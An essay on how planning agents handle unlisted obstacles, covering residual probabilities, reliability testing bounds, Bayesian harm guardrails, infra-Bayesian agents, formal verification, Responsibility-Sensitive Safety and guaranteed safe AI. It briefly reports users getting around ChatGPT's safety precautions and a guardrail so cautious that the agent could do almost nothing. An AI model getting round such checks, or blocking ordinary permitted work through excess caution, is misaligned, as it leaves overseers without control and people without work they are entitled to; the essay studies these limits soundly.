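The man at McCarthy's railway crossing doesn't need a default assumption about trains if he uses probabilities. Suppose he puts the chance that a train hits him on the tracks at one in ten thousand, and taking the bridge takes five minutes longer. He can weigh that risk of death against the extra five minutes, and most people would take the bridge.

A planning agent can use a single probability to cover every obstacle, including those nobody has listed. If a car failed to start on two of the last thousand mornings, its driver can put the chance of failure tomorrow at about 0.002 without considering specific causes, such as a dead battery or a potato in the tailpipe. Probabilities also let an agent compare plans by how likely each is to fail and how bad a failure would be.

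Decision theory combines the two. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, gives the standard rule for the expected value of an action A:

EV(A) = Σ U(O) · prob(O/A)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the value of an outcome, and prob(O/A) is its probability if the agent does A. The rule assumes that the outcomes exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that the agent knows the probability of each. Ending the list with "anything else" is an easy way to cover every possibility, but it is much harder to say how probable or how bad that entry is.

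Pollock agrees that agents in the real world must plan with probabilities and values, but he denies that they can look for the plan with the highest expected value. His example is an office robot that has to deliver a copy of a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivering it to office 1 is slightly better. Recharging the battery is also worth something in itself, so delivering to office 2 and then recharging is better than only delivering to office 1, and delivering to office 1 and then recharging is better still. A planner can nearly always add another useful errand, so there is generally no best plan. A planner avoids this problem if it only needs a plan whose chance of failure is low enough.

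### Safe enough

*Epsilon-Safe Planning*, which Goldman and Boddy (2013) wrote in 1994, proposes a planner that looks for a plan with a probability of at least 1 − ε of achieving the goal, where ε is a small number chosen by the user. They took the idea from engineers of risky systems, who often specify a maximum failure rate because they cannot, or would rather not, put a value on every outcome. The limit also saves work, because the planner can ignore unlikely outcomes once the rest of the plan is good enough. Since ε limits only the chance of missing the goal, a safety argument would need a separate limit on the chance of harm, though the calculation has the same form.

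The plan is a tree that branches wherever an action has an uncertain outcome. In one example, a skier checks the road to a resort, Snowbird. If the road is clear, she drives there. Otherwise, she tries the road to another resort, Park City. The planner multiplies the probabilities of the outcomes along each path and adds up the results for the paths that end at the goal. It can do this before the plan is complete, which gives an upper bound on the probability of success and shows which unfinished branch could add most to that probability.

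Multiplying in this way assumes that the outcomes are independent, given the preconditions in the model. Goldman and Boddy show how badly this can go wrong. They put the chance of a blizzard at 0.1, and the chance that a road is clear at 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise. Each road is then clear with probability 0.9091. If the planner treats the roads as independent, the chance that both are closed is 0.0909 × 0.0909, or about 0.008, and a planner with ε = 0.05 accepts the plan. But a single blizzard closes both roads. The correct figure is

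0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.081

which is ten times higher, so the planner should have rejected the plan. Park City adds less than one percentage point to the chance of skiing, and Goldman and Boddy suggest that a sufficiently keen skier should think about Switzerland.

The proposed remedy is to build a network of dependencies alongside the plan, in which the blizzard affects both roads. This works if the modeller knows that blizzards close roads. If the model has no term for blizzards, nothing in it connects the two roads, and Park City looks like a good fallback even though it is nearly worthless.

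A planner can allow for a cause it cannot identify. *Planning for Contingencies*, by Pryor and Collins, describes a planner called Cassandra and a soft-drink machine that sometimes takes the money and delivers nothing. Cassandra represents this with an "unknown" precondition, which determines whether the can comes out but which the planner can neither perceive nor affect. It then makes one plan for each outcome. However, someone has to tell Cassandra that the machine is unreliable. Pryor and Collins assume that the planner knows every source of uncertainty and all its possible outcomes, and Cassandra does not handle outside events during the plan. It also does not use probabilities, so it cannot judge whether a contingency is worth planning for.

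### The residual probability

Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward, and its model includes six conditions: a charged battery, undamaged wheels, a correct map, a working lift, a clear corridor and an unlocked door. Each holds with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.999⁶, or about 0.994.

This is the chance that the plan succeeds only if nothing else can stop it. The *residual probability*, r, is the probability assigned to all causes of failure that the model does not name. Here it is the chance that one of them stops the robot even though the six named conditions hold. The probability of success is then

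P(success) = (1 − r) · p₁ · p₂ · … · p₆

With r = 0.01, this comes to 0.99 × 0.994, or about 0.984. If engineers make each named condition ten times less likely to fail, the probability of success rises to 0.989. If they make all six certain to hold, it rises only to 0.990. A hospital that insists on ε = 0.005 therefore cannot accept the plan, however much it spends on batteries and lifts.

The chance that at least one of the six conditions fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, 0.006, whether or not they are independent, so dependence hardly matters here. It matters much more for plans with a fallback, like the second ski road, because the fallback's value depends on its chance of working when the main plan has failed.

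The value of r cannot come from the model, since it concerns what the model leaves out. An engineer could ask experts for an estimate, but they would be guessing about causes they cannot name. Another possibility is the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a method of developing software that has succeeded on all n of its projects so far. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project succeeds is

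(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, the next product therefore still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Even this figure holds only if the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The remaining way to estimate the probability of failure is to run the robot many times and count the failures. The count includes every failure, even those from causes nobody named.

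### What a clean record supports

Suppose the robot fails on each run with an unknown probability p, the runs are independent, and n runs produce no failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out values of p for which that luck has a probability below 0.05. The largest value that remains satisfies

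(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n. This is the *zero-failure bound*. Three hundred clean runs support the claim that p is below 0.01, and three thousand support 0.001. The "95%" describes the method: if p were above the bound, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that p is below the bound with probability 0.95, which would require a prior opinion about p.

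For a medicine-delivery robot that can stop when it gets stuck, three hundred runs may be enough for a hospital. Some systems must be far more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Even at that rate, the probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years is about 0.1, and each aircraft has several critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements had prompted their earlier paper.

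Meeting the airliner figure under the zero-failure bound requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

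Removing bugs as they appear does not help much. Butler and Finelli used failure data from a real program and generously assumed that the program would keep improving at the same rate. Reaching the target would mean removing 23 bugs, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures are found first, so the remaining ones are steadily harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

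Engineers build very reliable hardware from less reliable parts by using several at once, and they can try the same with software. For example, three teams could write separate versions of a program, with the system failing only if at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about 10⁻² per hour. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even teams that never communicate make mistakes on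 the same ones.

Testing cannot establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷ hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures. The testers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate several hundred times lower than the real one.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can check at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. They set this case aside because aircraft controls are nothing like that. A planning agent that makes one important decision a day might qualify, but testers would have to run those decisions in a simulator, which contains only the conditions its designers thought of.

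Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior opinion and revise it in the light of evidence. For an observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance, the chance that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours without failure. An observer with a strong prior opinion can claim more. But in their example, someone who wants even odds on a million hours after testing for a thousand must already more or less believe in the million before testing. The tests then add very little, and the claim needs other support.

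According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

All these calculations also assume that future conditions resemble the tested ones. If the hospital records three hundred deliveries without a failure in June and the cleaners change to a different floor polish in December, the June runs come from a different distribution than the December ones, and 3/n no longer bounds the probability of failure in December. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of actual use, and they warn that results from one environment do not carry over to another. A bad repair can also make the system less reliable by any amount, so confidence in the repaired system has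 to come from a new period without failures.

This assumption is harder to meet for a planning agent than for a flight controller. The agent may compose a new plan for each task, so testers can't run that plan in advance. They run plans the same planner made for other tasks and hope that the next task comes from the same mixture. But an unmodelled condition often turns up because something about the task has changed.

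### The sea monster and the sample space

McCarthy thought that probabilities did not address his problem. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, part of his 1980 article on circumscription, he considers the suggestion that a program could ignore the bridge and the sea monster because they are improbable. One of his two objections is that the situation in the puzzle has no probability. The probability of a bridge, given three missionaries and three cannibals with these odd habits, is the probability of all of it together divided by the probability of the missionaries and cannibals, and nobody can say what the second probability is.

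McCarthy thought the other objection was more important. A probability needs a *sample space*, a set of possibilities to distribute it over. He argued that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle, with no bridge and no monster, before they consider such possibilities. He wrote that "we usually don't even introduce the sample space" in which a monster would have a probability.

The standard way to solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by computer uses Saul Amarel's description of each state, which gives the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are 32 such triples, including those that break the rules. None of them represents a river in which a monster has swallowed the boat, so no assignment of probabilities to the triples can cover that event unless someone first changes the description.

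A probabilist can reply that the monster doesn't need its own probability, because there are only two possibilities to consider: the crossing goes as the model predicts, or it doesn't. The second includes monsters, leaks and anything nobody has imagined. A ferry company that knows how many of its crossings went wrong can give it a reasonable probability. The cannibals example is also unfair, because a puzzle has no record of past outcomes, while real plans usually belong to some class that does.

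This reply works for deciding how much to trust a plan, but less well once the agent starts to learn things. Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis according to how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If the rowers see a long dark shape in the water, they can estimate how likely that sight would be if there were a monster. They can't do the same for "something else goes wrong", which is too indefinite, so they can't use the rule to calculate its new probability. They can raise this residual probability, and probably should, but they have to choose the amount without using the rule.

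A residual probability also gives little guidance about what to do. Someone who suspects a leak can bring a bucket. Someone who assigns 0.01 to unnamed trouble can only take general precautions, such as staying close to the bank, or choosing a plan that is easy to abandon. And the number should differ between plans, because a route the robot has taken a thousand times deserves a smaller residual than one it has just invented. If an agent gives both the same residual, it cancels out of the comparison, and the agent chooses as though there were none. (An agent that selects among many plans by mistaken estimates has a further problem, which belongs to the question of whether search seeks out gaps.)

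McCarthy's point about the order of events still holds despite the reply. The residual probability covers the causes that "the model does not name", so an agent needs a model before it can assign that probability, and McCarthy proposed default reasoning to supply one. An agent can use defaults to form a model of the normal case and a probability to express how far to trust it.

### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

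An agent can keep many models and refuse to act when any credible one predicts harm, instead of relying on one model and a probability for everything outside it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out what this would guarantee in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They want a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. The true risk depends on the true theory of the world, which nobody knows, so they look for an upper bound on the risk that one could in principle calculate from data.

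They introduce the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule that member, but if the committee follows whoever predicts the most harm, it can never underestimate the risk. Real theories differ in plausibility, so the bound should ignore those that the evidence has made very improbable.

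Suppose three theories remain, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 given the data. Under these theories, the chance that a certain action causes harm is 0.001, 0.02 and 0.5 respectively. The average, weighted by probability, is about 0.008. A guardrail that rejects any action with a risk above 0.05 allows this one if it uses the average, but rejects it if it uses the highest of the three estimates, 0.5.

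To decide which theories count, Bengio and colleagues list them from most to least probable. A theory stays in if its probability is at least α times the total for itself and every theory above it. Call the resulting set S, the true theory τ*, and its prior probability P(τ*). Their main result is that if α < δ · P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment and for every proposed action x:

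P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, τ) for any theory τ in S

The proof starts from the fact that the true theory generates the data. The chance that its probability ever falls below δ · P(τ*) is therefore at most δ. The probabilities of all theories add up to 1, so as long as the true theory's probability stays above that level, its share of any total of theories' probabilities is larger than α, and the theory stays in S. The largest harm prediction in S is then at least as large as the true theory's.

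Unlike the zero-failure bound, this result does not require the data to be independent draws from a fixed source. The world may change over time, provided that the true theory describes how it changes. For independent draws, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result, in which the guardrail uses only the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. That bound holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not specify how much is needed.

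Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a toy problem with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level counts as an explosion and ends the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were common with α close to 1, because the guardrail rejected little. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages over theories. For actions whose true chance of harm was one half, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated that chance. At the settings the theorem covers, the agent could do hardly anything, and the paper lists excessive caution first among its open problems.

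The guarantee depends on P(τ*), the prior probability of the true theory. If it is zero, no positive α satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee. More data do not help, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. If no theory about the river includes a monster, even the most cautious one leaves out that danger, whatever it assumes about currents and leaks. Even when the true theory is among the candidates, someone has to know its approximate prior probability to choose α.

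Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this requirement. They note that, for independent data, if the true theory is missing, the probability moves to the theories that fit the data best overall. Those theories can still be wrong about harm, especially if harm is rare. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that no single theory has to describe everything correctly. They leave finding such bounds as an open problem.

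### Sets of probabilities

One way to claim less about the world is to use a set of probability distributions. Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers, and each pays one unit with some probability. The agent has reason to believe that the first probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8, but it knows nothing else. The probabilities may change from one pull to the next, and an opponent may even choose them. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to add a prior over the possible values. An agent that reasons with sets keeps every distribution that fits the two ranges and judges each action by its *lower expectation*, the worst expected reward over the set:

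lower E[f] = the smallest E_P[f] for any distribution P in the set

Here f is the reward. The first lever guarantees an average of 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the agent pulls the second. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases like this, where one has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of such reasoning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020. The theory is motivated by the requirement that limits the harm bound. An agent's world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no list of hypotheses that a computer can handle will include a complete and exact description of that world. A set of environments can still contain the true one,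 because defining the set only requires stating some of the true environment's properties. In the example, the agent gets its average of 0.4 as long as the probabilities stay within the ranges, even though it has no theory of how anyone chooses them.

The theory also has to say how such an agent learns. Its basic object is a probability distribution μ over possible histories together with two numbers, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a reward f at

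λ · E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out some possible histories, a Bayesian discards them, but the infra-Bayesian rule adds what the agent would have earned in them to the offset b. The agent's worst-case calculation still includes the whole situation in which it made its plan, so the update alone gives it no reason to abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. With only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their program behaves exactly like a Bayesian one in that case.

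In their most informative experiment, an agent chooses between two levers, which give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The better lever also occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000 units, but only in "risky" worlds and never in "safe" ones. In the experiment, 99% of the worlds were risky. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent did not. A Bayesian agent that correctly put this probability at 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, and each met a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that put it at 1% met one in 65% of runs.

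The reported losses correspond to a catastrophe on about one pull in a hundred in a risky world, an average loss of 10 units per pull. An agent that gives such worlds a probability of 0.01 expects to lose only 0.1 units per pull, while the better lever earns it an extra 0.4. Pulling that lever is therefore correct by the agent's own figures, which explains the bad result.

When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better lever for no benefit. Its median regret (its loss compared with an agent that knew everything) was 39.6 units. A Bayesian agent with the right prior had a median regret of 0.4 but met a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs.

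Aryal and colleagues have therefore shown that the method protects against a bad prior, and what the agent gives up in exchange. The trap experiment doesn't show that it protects against an unlisted hazard, because both kinds of agent had the trap among their hypotheses from the start. Their program also handles only single decisions with a few possible outcomes. They describe extending it to plans of several steps as future work.

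The guarantee holds only if the set of distributions contains the true one. If the second lever can drop to 0.1, the agent's guarantee of 0.4 is false. If the designer widens both ranges to run from 0 to 1, they are certain to contain the truth, but the worst case is then zero for both levers and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The river crossing has the same problem. If the set includes a monster that swallows any boat on any route, every plan for crossing has the same worst case. To get useful advice, the designer has to leave the monster out and assume, as Hempel's physicists do, that nothing of the kind is there.

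## Proving safety within a stated model of the world

A designer who leaves the monster out of the model can still prove that no boat in the model sinks. This is an example of formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Its advocates claim such results only for the model, not for the river itself, and they set out the model so that others can object to it.

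A proof covers every case in the model, which no amount of testing can do. A few lines of algebra can prove a braking program safe at every speed in the model, while testers who try ten thousand speeds leave infinitely many untested. Tests are also a weak guide to what an adversary or an unusual user will find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

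Results from one plan are also a poor guide to the next, even when they come from a good simulator. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain why in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Suppose a traffic simulator predicts the accident rate of one driving program to within one in a billion. Engineers then change the program, and the new version has a one in a hundred million probability of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not include confused drivers, and the earlier comparison could not have revealed this because the old program never confused anyone.

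However, a proof has the same weakness if its model omits confused drivers. But verifiers can offer a model that anyone can read. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This helps a regulator challenge a particular number. It helps less with omissions, because a reader has to think of confused drivers to notice that they are missing.

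### Checking every case

In model checking, a program explores every state that the system can reach in a finite model. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "eventually" and "until". For a hospital robot, the requirement might be that the robot is never in a doorway while the fire door is closing. If the program finds a violation, it returns the steps that lead to the violation, which an engineer can replay. If it finds none after covering all the states, no sequence of steps in the model breaks the requirement. The difficulty is the number of states, since thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion combinations and each further fact doubles that number.

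In theorem proving, a person or a program reasons with symbols instead of visiting each state, and a checker confirms each step of the argument. This works even for infinitely many states. A common method is to prove by induction that the system starts in a safe state and every permitted step from a safe state leads to another safe state. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes such a proof for cars that follow one another in a lane. Its model combines the choices of a car's controller with continuous motion, and the KeYmaera X theorem prover confirmed that cars in this model never collide if they obey certain rules.

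### Plans that work from every modelled state

An agent that does not know its exact situation can look for a *conformant plan*, one that reaches the goal from every state in a given set without any observations along the way. If S₀ is the set of possible starting states, the plan π has to satisfy

Goal(result(π, s)) for every s in S₀

If an action can have several outcomes, the plan must reach the goal whichever of them occurs.

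For example, suppose a robot has lost track of its position in a corridor of five squares, numbered from the left, and has to reach square 1. Each move left takes it one square to the left, or leaves it where it is if it is already on square 1. The plan "move left four times" is conformant because the robot starts at most four squares from square 1, and any extra moves leave it there. The robot can follow this plan without sensing its position or assigning probabilities to the squares it might have started on.

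But "every" covers only the five states in the model. If a cleaner leaves a trolley between squares 2 and 3, a robot that starts on square 5 gets stuck on square 3. The theorem still holds, because no state in the model includes a trolley. If the modeller adds the trolley, there are ten possible starting states, five with it and five without, and no conformant plan exists because the robot cannot get past the trolley. A larger set of states makes the proof more relevant to the real corridor, but it can also leave the robot with nothing to do except call for help.

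Listing states one by one also brings back the original problem of listing obstacles. A designer can avoid some of this work with a *bounded disturbance*, an error that may take any value up to a fixed limit at each step. If f gives the next state when all goes as intended, the widened model is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, where |wₜ| ≤ W

Here aₜ is the action at step t, wₜ is the error and W is its limit. The proof has to hold for every sequence of errors within the limit, so the designer doesn't need to know what causes the errors. A worn wheel, a sloping floor and a draught are all covered if together they never push the robot further than W in one step. This helps with the qualification problem because the theorem covers some causes that nobody has thought of.

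Proving safety for the worst case makes the robot more cautious. A robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide has 0.7 m to spare on each side. If it can drift by up to 5 cm for every metre it travels, then in the worst case it reaches the wall after 14 m, so it has to stop before then and measure its position. If the designer doubles this limit on drift to allow for a worse floor, the robot has to stop within 7 m. With a limit large enough to cover a person shoving it, the robot could hardly move, and a shove that exceeded the limit would still be outside the model.

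### A theorem about stopping

The distance a vehicle needs to stop shows what happens when the world goes outside such a limit. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at speed v when an obstacle appears. It continues at that speed for a reaction time ρ and covers a distance of vρ. It then brakes with deceleration b, so it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/(2b). The total is

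d = vρ + v²/(2b)

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², this comes to 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m. A lower speed, a quicker reaction or harder braking shortens the distance, so any vehicle that travels at no more than 15 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more will stop within 26.25 m. This theorem covers infinitely many combinations of speed, reaction time and braking, and anyone can check it.

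On ice, the vehicle may brake at only 1.5 m/s². It then needs 7.5 + 75 = 82.5 m to stop. If the obstacle is 26.25 m away, the vehicle hits it at about 13 m/s, having lost only 2 m/s of its speed. The theorem is still true, but one of its conditions is braking of at least 6 m/s², so it does not apply here.

The designer could lower the limit on braking to 1.5 m/s², and the theorem would then cover this ice as well as dry roads. But even on dry roads, the vehicle would have to keep 82.5 m clear in front of it or slow to about 8.2 m/s, the speed from which it can stop within 26.25 m at the lower limit. If it slowed down, it would spend most of its time driving at little more than half the speed that was safe.

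### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a real road the obstacle is often another car, so a proof of safety also needs assumptions about that car's driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving car company Mobileye, admit that no car can be certain of avoiding accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has others on every side and can't guarantee that they won't hit it, whatever it does. Avoiding such positions altogether would mean "staying in the parking lot".

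They therefore set out to prove something weaker, that a self-driving car will never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and replaces "reasonable" with numbers. For one car behind another in a single lane, the numbers are the rear car's reaction time ρ, the most it can accelerate during that time (a), the least it will then brake (b_min) and the most the front car will brake (b_max). With v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, the safe distance is

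d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, in the worst case where it is still speeding up as the front car brakes. The last term is the distance the front car covers. If both cars are doing 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 15 m. This is less than 26.25 m because the front car also needs room to stop.

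Whenever the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make the proper response, which is to start braking at b_min or harder within the reaction time and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction over time. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and there is no collision as long as the distance stays safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, the proper response brings the car to a safe distance or a standstill without a collision, and the argument starts again from there.

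*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines an RSS rule in general form as a pair (P, α), where P is a condition and α is a control strategy, with a lemma that carrying out α from any state in which P is true causes no collision. The complicated program that normally drives the car need not be verified, because a simpler controller takes over and carries out α when P is about to become false. This approach is attractive for planning agents, whose planners are usually far too complicated to verify.

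The parameter values determine how often the lemma applies. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies and there may be a crash. Raising b_max from 8 to 10 m/s² in the example increases the safe distance to about 18 m. With no limit on b_max, the distance would be 29 m because the rear car would have to treat every car in front as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule, and they want regulators to set the values. Some of the proof's assumptions are therefore decisions about what drivers may expect of each other, rather than findings about what cars can do. These decisions settle who is to blame if the front car hits a fallen boulder and stops dead, but the people in the car behind may still be injured, and a safety argument usually has to cover injuries.

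### Slime eels and icy valleys

Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined RSS in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Intel funded the project, employed Weast, and was using RSS with Mobileye in a fleet of test cars, so their criticism came from people who wanted the method to work. They first rederived the safe distance by comparing stopping distances, and got the same formula. But when they modelled the motion of the two cars, they found collisions that the formula misses.

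The formula compares where the cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s². If we ignore the reaction time, the rear car stops after 39.1 m and the front car after 37.5 m, so the formula requires a gap of 1.6 m. But two seconds after they start braking, the rear car has covered 34 m and the front car 24 m, so the initial gap has to be at least 10 m. With an initial gap of 5 m, the cars collide after about 0.6 s, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's.

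The original proof misses this case because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. This assumption appears in one line of the proof but not in the statement of the lemma. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover the missing case. This somewhat weakens the claim that proofs make their assumptions explicit, since this assumption was in print and people who went over the derivation still didn't see that it mattered. A theorem prover offers some protection because it rejects any step that relies on a condition missing from the theorem.

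Such a proof offers no protection against facts left out of its model, and Koopman and colleagues list many. The front car may have better brakes than the ones it was built with. It may brake on a cleared strip of road while the car behind is on ice. Brakes work less well when they overheat or get splashed by a puddle. A lorry may spill its load across the road, as one carrying slime eels did. In their most elaborate example, one car follows another at a long distance on an icy hill. The front car slides down into a valley, up the other side and then backwards into the car behind, which is by then sliding too.

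Conservative limits deal with many of these cases, but they greatly restrict what the agent can do. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second. The distance is about 695 m if the rear car is on ice and the front car has a good surface under it, but about 40 m if both have good surfaces. A 695 m gap is impractical on a warm, dry day. A milder "worst case" that covers nearly all conditions would allow a shorter gap, but Koopman and colleagues object that a limit that holds only with some probability "simply buries the problem".

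They suggest dividing the conditions under which a car may drive into many small regions, such as a flat dry road or a steep icy one, and proving safety separately within each. A statistical estimate then determines which region the car is in. It can use indirect evidence. For example, a car that approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather should switch to a region that allows for ice before it detects any, and a ball that rolls into the street is a reason to expect a child. If the proof for each region is sound, and the region includes limits on what other vehicles do, then

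P(collision) ≤ P(actual conditions lie outside the chosen region)

Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty around, but it puts the uncertainty in one place, where engineers can measure it. The proofs cannot reduce the number on the right, so if a car chooses the wrong region once in 100,000 hours, this argument cannot support a claim of fewer than one collision in 100,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for one death in a billion hours.

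The paper already addressed part of the criticism by allowing different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. It also stated that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. So there is little disagreement about the theorem. The remaining problem is practical, because a car has to detect that it is on ice before it can use the parameters for ice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general, including ones that diagnose diseases or manage data centres. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the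 world model, using either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI system can be a black box, because the verifier can check each output instead of the program that produced it. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect a world model to be easier to understand than a skilled agent, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing well. People could then inspect the model and the specification even if they could not follow the plan.

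Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws |
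| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the opinions of a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: a complete formal account of everything people might want |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

A sound abstraction is a simplified model that allows for everything the detailed model allows for. Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees strong only at levels 8 to 10 of the verifier's scale. Level 8 requires a known limit on how much a finite search has left uncovered, and level 10 requires everything level 9 does, plus a proof short enough for people to read.

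A strong component does not make up for a weak one, so even a flawless proof about a black-box simulator applies only to the simulator. The top level for world models is to use none and prove that the specification holds in every possible world. This would avoid the qualification problem, since there would be no model to be incomplete. But without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. An engineer could prove that a robot's controller never commands a force above 10 newtons, but not that the robot never hurts anyone.

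The definition of guaranteed safe AI also requires the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification. This is Hempel's assumption of completeness, now as a condition the designers have to meet. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend meeting it by conservative over-approximation, allowing for more than can really happen. For instance, since they don't expect anyone to write an accurate and readable model of human behaviour, the model can contain a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever the person does. This works like a bounded disturbance and has the same drawback. A robot that allows for a pedestrian who may step in any direction at any moment has to stay well away from pedestrians.

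They also show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a plan of n steps provably meets the specification within the model, then one should believe that the plan will meet it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

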